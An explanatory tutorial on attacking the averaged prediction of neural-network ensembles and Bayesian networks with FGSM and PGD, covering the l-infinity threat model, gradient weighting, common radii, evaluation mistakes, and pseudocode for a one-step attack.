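# Attacking the averaged prediction of several neural networks with FGSM and PGD in the l-infinity ball

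## What does it mean to attack an average of networks?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier answer wrongly. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts pictures into classes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of two pictures of a panda that a person cannot tell apart, only one of which the network labels correctly.

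Many classifiers average the outputs of several networks, partly because the average tends to be more accurate than any single network and partly because disagreement among the networks can indicate uncertainty. To fool such a classifier, an attacker must find one change to the input that makes the averaged prediction wrong.

### From an input to a loss

A digital image enters a network as a list of numbers, one for each pixel or three for each pixel in colour, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions turn this list into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

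p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability.

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly a prediction p misses the true label y. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, L(p, y) = −log p_y. The loss is about 0.4 when that probability is 0.67 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

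Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss on fixed images, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Both use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers. Continuing back to the image gives the gradient with respect to the input, which contains, for each input value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

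To compute this gradient, the attacker needs to know the networks' internals. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines a white-box attack as one in which the adversary knows the architecture, the weights and any other necessary details. For networks with random weights, *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) also lets the attacker draw samples from the distribution of those weights. Assuming this much access favors the attacker, but a defender who wants to know the worst case has no reason to assume less.

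### Where the members come from

The most direct way to get the M networks in the average, called its members, is to train them separately. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) gave every member the same architecture and the whole training set, and varied only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They recommended five members as a default and averaged their class probabilities. The method has hardly changed since. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) follows it and uses the spread of the members' probabilities to measure uncertainty.

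The members can also come from a Bayesian neural network (BNN), which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. The modeller starts from a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing any data, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which measures how well a given setting of the weights fits the training labels. After rescaling, the product is the posterior. The BNN's prediction is the average of the predictions from all possible weight settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. This average is an integral with no closed form, so practitioners draw M settings from the posterior and average their predictions.

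Sampling a network's weights from the posterior is hard. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the current weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface that the posterior defines. Each cycle gives the particle a fresh random momentum, simulates its path, then accepts or rejects the end point as the next sample (Neal, 2012, *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*). If HMC runs for long enough, it produces samples from the true posterior, but this takes a lot of computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, spread the work over 512 specialised processors and report that one sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

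Variational inference gives up exactness for speed. It searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015), each weight has a learned mean and standard deviation, which doubles the number of parameters. To sample a network, one draws random noise for each weight, scales it by the standard deviation and adds the mean.

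Dropout takes even less compute. This training technique switches off randomly chosen units of the network, and most users turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that leaving it on at test time amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. Several passes through the same network, each with different units switched off, then serve as several sampled networks.

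The distinction between ensembles and Bayesian networks is blurry. Izmailov and colleagues found that ensembles of separately trained networks matched HMC's predictions more closely than standard variational inference did. All of these methods give the attacker M networks whose gradients can be computed. But the members of a trained ensemble are the entire classifier, whereas M posterior samples only approximate an integral, so the average that the attacker works on may differ slightly from the one that gives the final prediction.

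### The attacker's problem

Write p_i(x) for the class probabilities that member i assigns to input x. The averaged prediction is

p̄(x) = (1/M) Σ_i p_i(x), with i running from 1 to M,

and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest entry in p̄(x). The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(p̄(x + δ), y) over all δ with |δ_j| ≤ ε for every input value j.

The altered input must stay inside the l-infinity ball of radius ε (epsilon) around x, so no single value changes by more than ε. The attacker maximises the loss of the averaged prediction, averaging the networks' probabilities first and then taking the logarithm once. Feng and colleagues recommend this form. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, instead maximise the average of the networks' losses, a different function that can have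 its maximum at a different input.

Every member receives the same altered image, so the attacker cannot choose a separate worst-case δ for each. A change that ruins one member's prediction may improve another's, which means δ has to be a compromise.

An attack on the average does not have to fool every member. Suppose there are three members and two classes, and a perturbation leaves the members with probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.60 for the true class. Two of the three are still right, but the average is 0.42, so the classifier is wrong because one confident mistake outweighs two less confident correct predictions. Fooling most of the members may also not be enough. If another perturbation leaves probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, two members are wrong but the average is 0.62 and the classifier is right. The attacker does have to fool at least one member, because if every member ranks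 the true class first, so does their average.

A high loss is not quite the same as a wrong answer. With ten classes, a loss above log 10 (about 2.30) guarantees an error, because the true class has less than a tenth of the probability and some other class must have more. A loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct answer. Between these values, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong classes. Attackers still maximise the loss because it changes gradually with the input and has a useful gradient, whereas the predicted class changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

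### Why the exact maximum is out of reach

A concave function, one shaped like a single dome, is easy to maximise because every uphill path leads to the top. A neural network's loss is not a concave function of its input. Most networks contain ReLUs, which are units that output max(0, a) for a weighted sum a. Each ReLU puts a kink in the loss, and the kinks are in different places for each network in the average.

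In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started searches from many random points in the ball around an image and found many widely spread local maxima of the loss. These maxima had similar values, which suggests that an attacker who finds only one of them may still do fairly well. But the experiments used single networks, and the result does not automatically extend to an average of networks.

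The attacker cannot feasibly try every candidate, even considering only the corners of the ball, where every value moves by exactly +ε or −ε. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, so the ball has 2^784 corners, a number with 237 digits.

There is probably no shortcut that always works, either. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether any adversarial perturbation exists in the l-infinity ball is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers. Their proof uses the fact that a ReLU network can compute any Boolean formula. An input that flips the network's answer can therefore encode an assignment that makes the formula true, and nobody knows an efficient general method for finding such assignments. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that finding the highest loss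 within a box of allowed perturbations is also NP-hard for some ReLU networks. A single network is an average with M = 1, so averages are no easier to attack in general.

These are worst-case theorems whose proofs use specially built networks, so a network trained on photographs may not be as hard to attack. The theorems still explain why attackers use approximations and why failing to find a perturbation is only weak evidence that none exists.

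### The approximations, from 2013 onwards

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They posed the problem the other way round, looking for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. They said the exact solution was hard to find and approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with different architectures or training data.

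A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the optimiser with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input value by ε in the direction of the sign of the loss gradient. They also tested whether averaging over many models would remove the problem, and found that it did not. On an ensemble of twelve networks trained to read handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, perturbations aimed at the whole ensemble caused an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations aimed at only one member still caused 87.9%.

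Mądry and colleagues wrote the attack as a maximisation over a set of allowed perturbations, as above, and made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard method for solving it. PGD takes many small signed steps and projects the result back into the ball after each one.

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, were among the first to attack Bayesian neural networks in this way. They estimated the averaged prediction from M posterior samples and applied FGSM to its loss. As ε grew, all four kinds of network they trained quickly lost accuracy, and the networks' measured uncertainty rose. The researchers concluded that this uncertainty might be useful for detecting attacks.

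Later work also attacks that uncertainty. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes perturbations that raise or lower a BNN's uncertainty. Researchers still use the older attacks as tests. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tests its networks against PGD with one step and with fifty, but it limits perturbations by Euclidean distance instead of using the l-infinity ball.

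### Scoring an attack

Researchers report the outcome as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack at a stated radius. For an averaged prediction, Feng and colleagues count an altered image as correctly classified if the true class has the largest mean probability. If a model correctly classifies 9,900 of 10,000 unaltered images, and 300 of those after the attack, its ordinary accuracy is 99% and its robust accuracy is 3%. An attacked model can score below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes because the attacker steers it away from the right answer.

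An approximate attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the robust accuracy measured with it is an upper bound on the accuracy under a perfect attack. A low value therefore shows that the model is not robust at that radius, but a high value may mean only that the search was poor.

Most of the experiments use three collections of small images, each with ten classes:

- MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels in size, of which 60,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing.
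- FashionMNIST has the same format and the same split but shows items of clothing; its makers presented it in *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) as a direct replacement for MNIST, and *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) rates it the more demanding test because of its more complex shapes and textures.
- CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, such as frogs, horses, ships and trucks, with 3,072 input values per picture.

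Sampling takes a lot of computation, which limits what these collections can show about Bayesian networks. The comparison by Feng and colleagues has HMC results only for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and its CIFAR-10 members come from variational inference and dropout.

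## What does the l-infinity radius constrain?

Robust accuracy means little unless the radius is given. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), one undefended CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 92% of unaltered images, 39% when each input value may change by up to 1/255, and almost none at 4/255.

### A cube around the input

The l-infinity norm of a perturbation is the size of its largest single entry:

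‖δ‖∞ = max_j |δ_j|

Limiting the change in each value to ε therefore limits this norm to ε. If an input had only two values, the allowed inputs would fill a square with sides of length 2ε, centred on x. With three values they would fill a cube, and for an image they fill a cube in 784 or 3,072 dimensions. Changing one value doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so the attacker can move all of them by the full ε at once. This takes the input to a corner of the cube, as a signed gradient step of size ε does.

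The result must also be a valid picture. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, nothing can be darker than 0 or brighter than 1, so the altered value j has to lie between

max(0, x_j − ε) and min(1, x_j + ε).

Attackers enforce both limits by clipping, or replacing any value outside the allowed range with the nearest value inside it. At ε = 0.3, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 can go anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, but a black pixel can only rise to 0.3. If a gradient step would darken a black pixel, clipping cancels the change. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) points out that clipping can make a noise perturbation smaller than intended. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) accordingly measures its perturbations after clipping.

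These limits do not depend on the number of members, M, so the attacker searches the same cube whether the classifier averages two networks or a hundred. Changing M changes only the loss at each point in the cube.

### The usual radii

Feng and colleagues use the radii below and describe them as the most common in the literature, especially because attacks at these radii make standard networks misclassify everything.

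| Images | Input values | ε | ε in brightness steps of 1/255 | Greatest Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 76.5 | 8.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 784 | 0.1 | 25.5 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 8 | 1.74 |

The last column gives the Euclidean length, ε√d, of a perturbation that changes all d input values by ε. For MNIST, where ε = 0.3 and d = 784, this is 0.3 × 28 = 8.4.

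A length of 8.4 is surprisingly large. The median Euclidean distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). The attacker can therefore move an image almost as far as the nearest different digit, but only by changing many pixels slightly. Turning one digit into another requires changing some pixels from black to white, which would take the image outside the l-infinity ball. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the effects of many small changes can still add up to more than the classifier's margin.

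MNIST allows a large radius because its pictures have high contrast. At ε = 0.3 the attacker can darken a white stroke to 0.7 and lighten the black background to 0.3, leaving a gap of 0.4. Carlini and colleagues say that people can often still read the digit, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable. High contrast also makes MNIST unusually easy to defend, because a filter that rounds every pixel to black or white would undo any change of 0.3 to a pixel that started at 0 or 1. Feng and colleagues note that many defences that work on MNIST fail elsewhere, so a good result on MNIST alone is weak evidence of robustness.

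### Shared budgets: l2, l1 and l0

Other norms limit the perturbation as a whole. The l2 norm is its Euclidean length, the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the l0 norm is the number of values that change, regardless of how much.

On CIFAR-10, an l2 limit of 1.74 would allow the attacker to change every value by 8/255, or to change three values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. On MNIST, an l2 limit of 8.4 would allow the attacker to turn 70 pixels from black to white, enough to redraw part of a digit. An l0 limit of 70 would also allow those 70 changes, but would rule out a faint change across the whole picture.

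A model that is robust under one limit may not be robust under another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model that withstands changes spread across the input may be much weaker against changes concentrated in a few values.

### Mistakes with units and centres

Many networks standardise their inputs by subtracting a mean μ from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation σ. A radius of ε in pixel units then becomes ε/σ, and the valid range becomes (0 − μ)/σ to (1 − μ)/σ. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) sets its radii in pixel units and converts them this way.

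Forgetting to convert ε from pixel units to standardised units weakens the attack. With a typical σ of 0.229 for the red channel, 8/255 in pixel units should become about 0.137 in standardised units. An attacker who applies 8/255 to the standardised values changes the real picture by only about 1.8/255, so the model looks more robust than it is. The opposite mistake is to apply ε = 8 to pixels that run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, which leaves the perturbation effectively unlimited.

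Making standardisation part of the model is safer, because the attack then works on raw pixels. *single attack pytorch resnet18*, an example script for the attack library Foolbox, does this. Working on raw pixels also suits an attack on an averaged prediction, because the networks may standardise their inputs differently but must all receive the same altered image.

Some preprocessing is harder to convert. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) studies a classifier that normalises each window of a signal by its own mean and standard deviation. A perturbation of the normalised values may then not correspond to any possible signal. The researchers instead perturb the original signal and compute gradients through the normalisation.

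An attack can also exceed the radius by centring the cube on the wrong image. A defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" combines predictions from a network's intermediate layers at several image resolutions, and the first published attack on it appeared to reduce its accuracy to nearly zero. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Each round started from the previous round's output and clipped around that output instead of the original image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and changes of up to 160/255 were possible after 20.

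Fort had co-written the defence and so had an interest in the outcome, but the attackers agreed that there was a bug. The corrected attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) stayed within 8/255 and still cut robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The defence was far weaker than its designers had reported, though not as weak as the faulty attack had made it appear. Checking that no value in the final image differed from the original by more than ε would have caught the error.

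### Larger radii

A cube with a larger radius contains every smaller cube around the same input, so any perturbation available at 4/255 is still available at 8/255. As ε grows, the maximum loss therefore cannot fall, and robust accuracy under a perfect attack cannot rise. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that the robust accuracy of a network trained to resist attack fell from 43.65% at 8/255 to 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and zero at 64/255. An approximate attack may break this pattern by searching the larger cube badly, so evaluators raise the radius to test the attack itself.

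At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same solid grey, as Carlini and colleagues observe, because every pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey. Any classifier must give all of these grey images the same label, so with ten equally common classes it is right on at most 10% of them. Averaging more networks cannot raise this limit, because every network receives the same grey image.

At ε = 1 the cube contains every possible image, so the attacker can substitute a picture from another class. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), any classifier should have zero robustness when the attacker faces no limit.

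### What a person notices

The radius limits how much each pixel value can change, but not how many pixels change. *VeilLens* (2026) compares two attacks with the same limit of 8/255. One altered 61.3% of the pixels and the other 99.3%. The second attack also had 7.7 times the LPIPS, a distance between images that compares the activations they produce inside a neural network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS in place of a pixel norm, citing earlier evidence that it correlates well with human judgements of similarity.

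Measured by LPIPS, 8/255 is a small change. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), attacks at that radius had a mean LPIPS of 0.067, slightly less than the 0.074 from cropping two pixels and resizing the image. A minority of the changes were visible on close inspection. *RAID* (2025) reports a mean of 0.09 at 8/255, rising to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255.

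LPIPS is only a stand-in for human eyes, however, and experiments with people give very different answers at the same radius:

- *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) mixed altered and unaltered images and told participants to look for perturbations. They identified 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.
- *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs side by side. They performed at chance at 4/255 and picked out the altered photograph 60.8% of the time at 8/255.
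- *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* tested 330 people on pictures of birds, after showing them examples of altered images. Most altered images were recognisable as such from 4/255, and the success rate passed 80% at 8/255.

The attacks, pictures and instructions all differed, so these figures do not give a single threshold of visibility. Visibility also depends on the attack, even at the same radius. In a second experiment in *Pushing the Frontier*, participants saw images altered by four attacks at 16/255 and had to select the half that looked most altered. They selected 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. Because participants had to choose half, these percentages rank the attacks by visibility but do not measure how often people would notice the changes unprompted.

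The radius also does not guarantee that people will still see the same thing in the picture. Fort showed a lecture audience two images attacked within the 8/255 limit and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. The audience mostly agreed with the fooled model, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. This evidence is anecdotal because it comes from two pictures and a restricted list of answers, but it raises the possibility that some "successful" attacks change what the picture appears to show.

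The cube also excludes changes that people would barely notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight rotation or shift can produce a large distance in any of these norms. For example, moving an MNIST digit sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels at the edge of a stroke white, which changes their values by 1, while the usual radius allows a change of only 0.3.

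### Whether it makes a good standard

Much of the norm's popularity comes from habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, all highly cited, used pixel norms, half of them because other papers had. Its own behavioural study found that no pixel norm fitted human perception. Several proposed replacements also failed, including structural similarity and distances between neural-network representations, so there was no obvious better measure.

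Carlini and colleagues accept that norm limits are a poor match for real threats, but defend them because an exact limit makes robustness claims testable and because a model that fails inside a small cube will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. This argument supports claims of failure better than claims of robustness, because even a perfect search that found no adversarial example would establish robustness only inside that cube.

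Some evidence also suggests that capping the change to each value is useful in itself. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) added such a cap to l1-limited attacks on ImageNet. A cap of 4/255 lowered the median LPIPS of one attack by about 68%, and a cap of 8/255 lowered that of another by about 38%. The paper claims that the cap reduces measured distortion, but does not claim that it makes the perturbations invisible.

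The more practical objection is to using a single value of ε. Scionis and colleagues found that rankings of defended models depend heavily on it. When they moved away from the usual radius, all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two places in the l-infinity ranking. They recommend plotting robust accuracy over a range of radii. For undefended networks, the usual radius can hide differences. The two CIFAR-10 architectures in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* score 39% and 38% at 1/255, but both score zero at 8/255. A small advantage from averaging could disappear in the same way, so comparisons between averaged predictions and single networks also need smaller radii, which Feng and colleagues also tested.

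## How does one gradient step (FGSM) approximate the worst perturbation?

FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation, for which the worst perturbation in the cube has an exact formula. How close that perturbation comes to the true worst case depends on how much the loss curves inside the cube.

### From a gradient to a corner of the cube

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the original input, with an entry g_j for each input value j. For a small perturbation δ,

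L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ_j g_j δ_j

This is the first-order Taylor approximation. L(x) is fixed, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum, which is the inner product of g and δ. Each δ_j appears in one term and has its own limit of ε, so the attacker can choose every δ_j separately. The best choice is +ε where g_j is positive and −ε where it is negative, and in both cases the term equals ε|g_j|. Together these choices give

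δ = ε · sign(g), with a predicted gain in loss of ε Σ_j |g_j| = ε‖g‖₁.

When g_j is zero, changing the value does not affect the approximation. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) defines the sign of zero as zero, which leaves that value unchanged.

With g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.01) and ε = 0.1, for example, the step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the predicted gain is 0.071. The third value moves as far as the first, although it adds only 0.001, because the l-infinity ball limits each value separately. If a value is clipped to the valid pixel range, the gain is smaller, but the step is still the best one for the approximation because the clipped value ends at the edge of its allowed range.

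The l1 norm explains why a faint perturbation can raise the loss so much. Suppose all 784 gradient entries of an MNIST image have the same size m. FGSM then raises the loss by 784εm, because every term is positive. If the attacker instead chose +ε or −ε at random for each pixel, most of the terms would cancel. The loss would typically change by about 28εm and would be equally likely to rise or fall.

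The damage grows only with the square root of the number of input values, because designers usually give a unit smaller starting weights when it has more inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had expected it to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved the square-root growth for untrained networks and found the same pattern after training, although strong regularisation weakened it.

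### When the approximation is good

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly, because the loss depends on the input only through one weighted sum, and the signed step moves that sum as far as possible within the l-infinity ball. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) derives the corresponding upper bound on the gap between the two class scores and shows that the signed step reaches it.

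*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) notes that FGSM is also guaranteed to find the worst perturbation for any loss whose gradient is constant throughout the ball. Only the signs of the gradient need to be constant, because each input value then pushes the loss in the same direction everywhere in the ball. The corner that FGSM chooses therefore maximizes the loss, even if the slopes vary in size.

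For other smooth losses, *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that FGSM falls short of the maximum by an amount of order ε². Halving a small radius therefore halves the predicted gain but cuts the error to about a quarter. The theorem does not say how small the radius has to be. The leading error term is

½ Σ_j Σ_k H_jk δ_j δ_k,

where H_jk is the rate at which slope j changes as input value k increases. An MNIST image has 614,656 such terms, so even slight curvature can add up if the terms do not cancel. In a ReLU network the logits consist of flat pieces, and the curvature comes from the kinks between the pieces and from the softmax and the logarithm.

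In practice the approximation is often good. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions closely matched their measurements. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network on FGSM perturbations of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. During the first part of training, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM.

### When curvature spoils it

Around the 23rd pass through the training data, the same network's accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero. To see why, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random point in the ball. The cosine, which is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass. The gradient at the image had become almost useless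 for predicting the gradient elsewhere in the ball.

A full step can also overshoot. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that had failed in this way after training at 8/255. FGSM steps of 2/255 caused many errors, but steps of 6/255 caused surprisingly few because they jumped over the region of wrong answers. Stepping backwards by 6/255, in the direction that should lower the loss, also caused many errors. An attacker can guard against overshooting by also trying shorter steps in the same direction, which stay inside the cube.

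Both of those networks had trained on FGSM images, so they may have adapted to this attack, but one-step attacks also level off on ordinary networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier with a one-step method aimed at a chosen wrong class. The classifier's accuracy fell from 78.4% on unaltered images to 30.8% at 2/255 and 27.2% at 8/255, then rose to 29.5% at 16/255. Accuracy cannot rise with the radius under a perfect attack, so the one-step attack at 16/255 must have missed perturbations that it found at 8/255.

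Some defences produce curvature as a side effect. *Certified Defenses* warns that training a network to have small gradients at the training images can make the loss bend sharply near those images. The small gradient then predicts a small increase in loss, although a large increase is available a short distance away. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes checking for this directly with the linearisation error, the gap between the predicted and the actual loss as a fraction of the actual loss. If this error rises when a defence is added, the defence may be stopping single-step attacks without making the model more robust.

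### The gradient of an averaged prediction

To attack an average of networks, the attacker needs the gradient of L = −log p̄(y), where p̄(y) is the mean of the members' probabilities for the true class. The factor 1/M cancels when the logarithm is differentiated:

∇L = −Σ_i ∇p_i(y) / Σ_j p_j(y)

Member i's own loss is L_i = −log p_i(y), so ∇p_i(y) = −p_i(y) ∇L_i. Substituting this gives

∇L = Σ_i w_i ∇L_i, with w_i = p_i(y) / Σ_j p_j(y).

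The gradient is a weighted average of the members' loss gradients. Rawat and colleagues derived this formula for their FGSM attack on Bayesian networks, using 100 posterior samples. With this formula, the attacker can save memory by processing one member at a time and keeping only its probability and gradient.

A member that is already fooled gives the true class a low probability and so gets a small weight. The small weight is appropriate because lowering that probability further would barely reduce the average.

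A very confident member gets a large weight, but its own gradient may be almost zero. For a member with two classes and a single logit z_i, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p_i)∇z_i. After weighting, its influence on the step is proportional to p_i(1 − p_i) times its logit slopes. The factor p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.25 for an undecided member, 0.09 at a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and 0.001 at 0.999. The FGSM step therefore depends mostly on undecided members, unless another member has much steeper slopes.

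FGSM can step in the wrong direction when it attacks an averaged prediction. Suppose two networks take a single input value, and ε = 0.3. The first gives the true class a probability of 0.999, and its logit has a slope of 30. The second gives it 0.6, with a logit slope of −0.5. At the starting point, the first network's probability has a smaller gradient than the second's, so the second determines the direction of the step. FGSM therefore raises the input value, and the average falls only from 0.80 to 0.78. Lowering the value by the same amount would have cut the first network's probability to 0.11 and the average to 0.37, which changes the predicted class.

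FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient is harmless in a single network unless the computer can no longer represent it accurately. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces many overestimates of robustness to rounding and to underflow, in which a tiny number becomes zero. When the attack targets the average of several networks, one network's small gradient matters even with perfect arithmetic, because the other networks' gradients can outweigh it before the attacker takes the sign. *TREND* (2020) calls a similar problem "gradient domination" in attacks that average the networks' gradients.

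### Three networks and one step

In this example, an ensemble of three networks assigns an input with two values to one of two classes. The networks give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which average to 0.600, so the ensemble classifies the input correctly. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each logit is a linear function of the input and that clipping has no effect.

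| Member | Probability before | Slopes of the logit | Gradient of own loss | Weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | (4, 1) | (−0.4, −0.1) | 0.500 | 0.668 |
| 2 | 0.8 | (3, 1) | (−0.6, −0.2) | 0.444 | 0.546 |
| 3 | 0.1 | (−2, 1) | (1.8, −0.9) | 0.056 | 0.130 |

Member 3 has by far the largest gradient, and it pulls the first input value upwards. But it is already wrong, so its weight is small and the other two members outvote it. The weighted sum is (−0.367, −0.189). Both entries are negative, so with ε = 0.3 the step is (−0.3, −0.3). (The unweighted sum is (0.8, −1.2), so an attack on the average of the losses would raise the first value.)

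The step lowers the average from 0.600 to 0.448, which flips the classifier's answer, even though members 1 and 2 still predict the true class and member 3's prediction has moved slightly towards it.

The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.3 × (0.367 + 0.189) = 0.167. It actually rises by 0.292, from 0.511 to 0.803, so the approximation underestimates the final loss by about 16%. The loss curves upward because members 1 and 2 become more sensitive as they lose confidence. The step still reaches the maximum loss over the square. Lowering the second value reduces the average everywhere in the square, and when the second value is at its lowest, lowering the first always reduces the average further. At the other three corners, the average is at least 0.56.

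The weights change with the input. For example, member 3's weight rises from 0.056 to 0.097 after the step. This adds curvature that a single network does not have, and one-step attacks do not account for it.

### Aiming at a chosen class

The attack so far is untargeted, since any wrong answer will do. To push the classifier towards a particular wrong class t, the attacker lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y, which reverses the sign of the step:

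δ = −ε · sign(∇L(p̄(x), t))

The weights also change to w_i = p_i(t) / Σ_j p_j(t), so members that already give t a higher probability get more weight. In the three-network example, member 3's weight rises to 0.75, but the step is still (−0.3, −0.3) because, with two classes, raising the probability of the wrong class is the same as lowering that of the true class. With more classes, the two attacks can take different steps.

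Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images could classify new FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones. They attributed this to "label leaking", in which FGSM uses the true label to make a simple, predictable change and the network learns to infer the label from that change. They therefore advised against testing robustness with one-step attacks that use the true label, and suggested targeting a random class or the one the network rates least likely. An untargeted attack can avoid the problem by using the model's predicted class instead of the true label. Teymourian and colleagues explain the same kind of jump in accuracy by the shape of the decision boundary, which expands around the points that FGSM reaches. Under either explanation, high accuracy on FGSM images is weak evidence of robustness for a network trained on such images.

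### The attack in pseudocode

The code below attacks the loss of the averaged prediction.

```
function fgsm_on_average(x, y, members, eps):
    p_bar = 0
    for each network f in members:
        p_bar = p_bar + softmax(f(x)) / M

    loss = -log(p_bar[y])
    g = gradient of loss with respect to x

    x_adv = x + eps * sign(g)
    return clip(x_adv, 0, 1)
```

The targeted attack uses t instead of y and a minus sign instead of a plus sign before eps. The step takes one forward and one backward pass through each member.

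If every member gives the true class a tiny probability, p_bar[y] can underflow to zero and make the loss infinite. A safer version computes log p_i(y) directly from each member's logits, then uses a library's log-sum-exp function to combine the results as log Σ_i exp(log p_i(y)) − log M. Both versions give the same value and gradient in exact arithmetic.

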